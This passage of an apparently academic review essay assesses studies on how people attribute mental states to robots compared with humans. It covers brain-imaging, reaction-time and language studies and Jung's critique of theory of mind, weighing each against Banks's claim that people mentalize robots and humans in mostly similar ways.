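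A word is also a cruder sign than an explanation. "She felt hurt when I left" and "it has never felt anything" both contain "felt", so counting words alone would treat them alike, while a coder reading the whole answer would not. This matters given the link with debates about authenticity, since someone who argues on a forum that companions only simulate love has to use words for feelings. And when a user starts a thread asking whether an AI companion is conscious, the replies are no longer implicit signs, because they answer the direct question that the researcher avoided.

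## Other laboratories' tests of the similarity claim

Banks scored what people concluded about an agent, for example that it was being sarcastic or that it would look for the ball in the box. Other researchers have timed people's answers or scanned their brains to study how they reach such conclusions. People can reach the same conclusion in different ways, as when two children both answer "twelve" to seven plus five, but one remembers the sum and the other counts on her fingers. Mentalizing could therefore be "mostly similar" for robots and humans in the conclusions people reach but not in how they reach them.

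### Is anthropomorphism the same thing as theory of mind?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, including mental states, to something that isn't human. Researchers often assume it is theory of mind applied to a non-human agent. In *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021) tested how far the two overlap.

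In their first experiment, 108 people watched *Partly Cloudy* in a brain scanner. The Pixar film lasts under six minutes and is about a cloud that makes dangerous baby animals and the stork that has to deliver them. The participants also answered a questionnaire about whether animals, natural objects and devices have traits such as consciousness and free will. One item was about "the average robot".

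The researchers looked at the theory-of-mind network, a set of brain regions that respond when people think about others' mental states (mentalizing). It includes the temporoparietal junction, above and behind each ear, and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. These regions responded more to scenes that invite mentalizing than to scenes of pain, even though the main characters were a cloud and a bird. But the response was not consistently stronger in people who generally credited non-human things with minds. The standardised slope was 0.04 (95% credible interval −0.04 to 0.12), which under the researchers' decision rule was inconclusive about whether the two were related.

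The analysis of the second experiment covered 241 people in the UK who watched the film online. After each of 16 scenes, participants rated how much a character had feelings, plans and similar capacities, and how well they felt able to understand and predict that character. Participants who attributed more of these capacities to the characters also felt better able to predict them. Their general tendency to anthropomorphise showed no such relationship, and neither measure was related to their accuracy on false-belief stories.

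The link between the two sets of ratings may be partly an artefact, because participants gave them side by side on the same seven-point scale. Anyone who favours high numbers would give high ratings on both. Participants also rated how well they felt they could predict the characters, which is different from predicting them correctly.

Hortensius and colleagues did not compare a robot with a human, so their results can't confirm or refute Banks's claim. But they fit her 2019 finding that people's opinions about robot minds need not correspond to their mentalizing.

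### What 155 studies have in common

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed direct comparisons in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a systematic review of 155 empirical studies from several disciplines. They found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behaviour appeared to alter this pattern. The robot's appearance and identity also mattered, as did the age and motivation of the person judging it.

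This ranking counts against a claim that people treat robots and humans identically, but Banks claimed only that people treat them mostly alike. The ranking would be the same whether robots came just behind humans or far behind them. The review also includes self-reports, in which people often answer direct questions about a robot's mind, and Banks herself found very large gaps between robots and humans on such questions.

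Thellman and colleagues also noted conflicts between self-reports and behavioural or neural evidence. *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024), which summarises their review, reports that indirect measures such as response times and anticipatory gaze have tended to show stronger attributions of mental states to robots than verbal answers do.

### Faster with humans

*Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on how people interpret where an agent is looking. The agents were two human actors, the humanoid robots NAO and Baxter, and a triangular object without eyes, made by editing a picture of a lectern. The agent appeared behind a table, faced forward for 0.4 seconds and then turned. In the first four experiments, a graspable object and a text bubble lay on the table. The last two used a microphone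 above the agent instead.

Participants pressed a key to say where the agent was looking, what it was looking at or what it was going to do. Tidoni and colleagues regarded "where" as a question about direction that people could answer without mentalizing. They regarded the other two questions as mentalistic because these concern what the agent sees or intends.

The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the movement with the largest significant gap between humans and robots in each main analysis.

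| Question | People | Movement | Human | Robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where, from the participant's side? | 74 | To the participant's left | 601 | 629 | 28 |
| 2. Where, from the agent's side? | 83 | To the participant's right | 619 | 651 | 32 |
| 3. Looking at what? | 95 | Towards the graspable object | 681 | 723 | 42 |
| 4. Going to do what? | 73 | Towards the object, to grasp it | 627 | 650 | 23 |
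| 5. Up or down? | 45 | Up | 425 | 466 | 41 |
| 6. Going to speak, or looking at the table? | 45 | Up, to speak | 457 | 481 | 24 |

Participants answered correctly about 96 to 98% of the time, and none of the experiments found a reliable difference in accuracy between humans and robots, although scores so close to perfect could make a difference hard to detect. The gap in speed was small but fairly consistent. In Experiment 3, the effect size for the graspable object was 0.67 standard deviations, so roughly three-quarters of participants were faster with the humans if the differences follow a normal distribution.

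Tidoni and colleagues attribute the gap to mentalizing. Their best evidence is that in Experiments 3 and 4 it disappeared when the agent looked up or down at nothing in particular. If people were simply slower to see a robot move, they should have been slower then too. Participants' familiarity with robots from the media made no difference.

But the "where" questions produced gaps of about the same size. In Experiment 2, people were again faster with humans when the agent turned towards either item on the table, but not when it looked up or down, which is the same pattern as in Experiment 3 with smaller effects. Experiments 5 and 6 are even harder to explain, because the gap was smaller when the question was about intention. Tidoni and colleagues suggest that an upward look made people think about the agent's mind even when the question was only about direction. That may be right, but they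 had predicted no difference in Experiment 5 and offered this explanation afterwards.

In Experiment 6, people took 435 milliseconds to decide that the triangle was going to speak, less time than they took for the humans. Tidoni and colleagues reasonably doubt that people mentalize triangles more easily than humans, and suggest that participants just noted which way the triangle moved. Speed is therefore an ambiguous measure, because a quick answer could mean that people mentalized easily or that they didn't mentalize at all.

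The participants also saw everything the agent saw, so they never had to set aside their own knowledge, as they would in a false-belief test. Tidoni and colleagues reply that false-belief tests measure the ability to compare conflicting views, and that understanding someone from their gaze usually doesn't require this ability.

Pekçetin and colleagues found a similar delay with live agents. Their 160 participants watched a woman or the humanoid robot Pepper perform actions such as waving or jogging behind a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time. After each action, participants rated the agent's capacity to act or its capacity to feel as "high" or "low". They rated the capacity to act as high about equally often for both agents but took longer to decide about Pepper. For the capacity to feel, they were also slower with Pepper and chose "high" less often.

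This study measured mind perception rather than mentalizing, and its ratings for acting didn't differ significantly, which doesn't establish that they were equal. Still, the same people took different amounts of time to give similar answers about the human and the robot. Their answers about feeling also show that similar results on one question don't guarantee similar results on another.

### Brain activity during a game

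In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) scanned 42 young men while they played rock-paper-scissors against a woman, two robots and a computer. One robot was humanoid, with a head, arms and hands, and the other was "mechanoid", with a forklift and expressive pixelated eyes. The researchers told participants that the robots played strategically and the computer played at random, but they had fixed all the wins and losses.

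Participants watched a video of their opponent before and after every three games, and most believed the video was live. The screen looked the same for all four opponents during the games, so differences in brain activity during play must have come from what participants knew or remembered about the opponent.

The researchers had predicted that activity would rise with human-likeness, from the computer through the mechanoid and humanoid robots to the woman. They found this trend in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, but not in every region they had selected. Comparisons between pairs of opponents suggest a simpler pattern, in which activity for the woman mostly differed from activity for the other opponents, and neither robot differed reliably from the computer. The exception was the right temporoparietal junction, where activity differed between the woman and the robots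 but not significantly between the woman and the computer.

Jastrzab and colleagues then reversed the order of the two robots, ranking the mechanoid above the humanoid, and the trend was stronger. Participants had rated the mechanoid as more fun and more competitive, perhaps because it pouted and slammed its forklift on the table when it lost, while the humanoid just lowered its arms and shook its head. The researchers concluded that how social a robot seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks.

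The evidence for this is thin. A linear trend across four opponents normally uses the weights 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the two trends are:

Human-likeness = 3 × human + humanoid − mechanoid − 3 × computer

Socialness = 3 × human + mechanoid − humanoid − 3 × computer

Subtracting one trend from the other leaves twice the difference between the robots, and that difference was not significant in any of the selected mentalizing regions. Both trends get most of their strength from the contrast between the woman and the computer. Jastrzab and colleagues describe the socialness analysis as exploratory and say it needs replication.

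Activity in the mentalizing regions was generally no higher during the games than at rest, even when participants played against the woman. Jastrzab and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too demanding, or that people think about others while resting. Either way, the scans show relative differences between opponents, but can't establish how much participants thought about any opponent's mental states.

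If the socialness finding holds up, it will support Banks's view that readable social cues matter more than a human appearance. The special status of the human opponent suggests the opposite. Participants saw the same screen whoever they were playing, so their brains may have been responding to the kind of opponent they had in mind, which is how the agent-class heuristic would work. They may also have been remembering how the woman behaved in the videos.

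An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only the label. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes a study in preparation at Princeton University in which 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations in a scanner. The researchers labelled some partners human and others AI, but all were the same AI system with the same instructions. People said more to the partners labelled human but used more mental-state phrases overall with those labelled AI. The second result is the opposite of what we would expect if people were reluctant to attribute mental states to machines. Most of the other language measures showed no reliable difference.

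These results are tentative because only three of the 12 language measures differed significantly, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.041, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests. The design is still valuable because it ruled out systematic differences in the partners' behaviour between the labels, which Banks could not do when she compared a robot with a human.

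### Which results would contradict Banks?

Banks's claim would be wrong if people drew clearly different conclusions about a robot and a human who gave the same cues. For example, a robot and a human might tell the same white lie in the same recorded voice. If 60% of listeners said the human lied to be kind and only 15% said the same of the robot, their answers would not be "mostly similar".

A delay of 42 milliseconds does not contradict Banks in this way, because people can make the same inference more slowly. Weaker activity in the theory-of-mind network is also compatible with similar answers. These findings qualify her claim by showing that reaching the same conclusion about a robot may take more effort, or rely less on the brain regions people use to understand one another.

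A difference in process would be a serious problem if people were not mentalizing the robot at all. They might infer the human's intention but answer questions about the robot by following a simple rule, as Tidoni and colleagues suspect participants did with the triangle. Banks would then have found similar answers without similar mentalizing, which is also the cue-reading objection. The experiments so far don't show that this happens with humanoid robots, and they can't show whether people believe that a robot's mental states are real.

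None of these laboratories used Banks's five tests. A researcher could usefully repeat her white lie and false-belief tests while timing the answers. If people mentioned the robot's wishes as often as the human's but took longer, the same participants would show both the similar outcome and the different process.

### Understanding without inference

All of these studies assume that people understand others by inferring hidden mental states. Malte Jung's essay *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* challenges that assumption. Jung writes mainly about robot design, but the argument also applies to the tests Banks used.

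Jung identifies three ideas behind the usual approach, which are that behaviour expresses inner states, that we understand behaviour by inferring those states, and that a passive observer has enough information to do so. Jung argues that people usually create meaning together as they respond to one another. A raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person waves back. Similarly, "thank you" is better understood as the response that a kind gesture calls for than as the product of inner gratitude.

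The last example supports the objection that people can explain Ray's white lie by a rule about manners. Banks's participants also had little chance to shape what the agent meant. In ordinary conversation, a listener who suspects sarcasm can laugh or ask "Really?", and the speaker's reply helps settle whether the remark was sarcastic.

The low rates of mentalistic explanation in the 2019 study give this argument some support. If people usually made sense of behaviour by mentalizing, more participants might have mentioned mental states, though people can also mentalize without putting it into words.

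The best reply is that Banks chose situations in which people need more than a sense of what normally comes next. Someone who knows only that people usually say thank you for presents can't tell a sincere thank-you from a white lie. In a false-belief test, the agent isn't there to respond, so the participant has to work out what it knows. Jung accepts that theory of mind explains some situations.

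This reply defends the tests but narrows the claim. Banks can say that people reason similarly about robots and humans when they have to work out a mental state, but we can't tell from her results how often they need to do that in everyday encounters with either. A researcher could study this by letting participants question the agent after an ambiguous remark. If they asked a human what she meant but assumed that a robot had made an error, they would be handling the misunderstanding differently, and a test with a single scored answer would not detect that.
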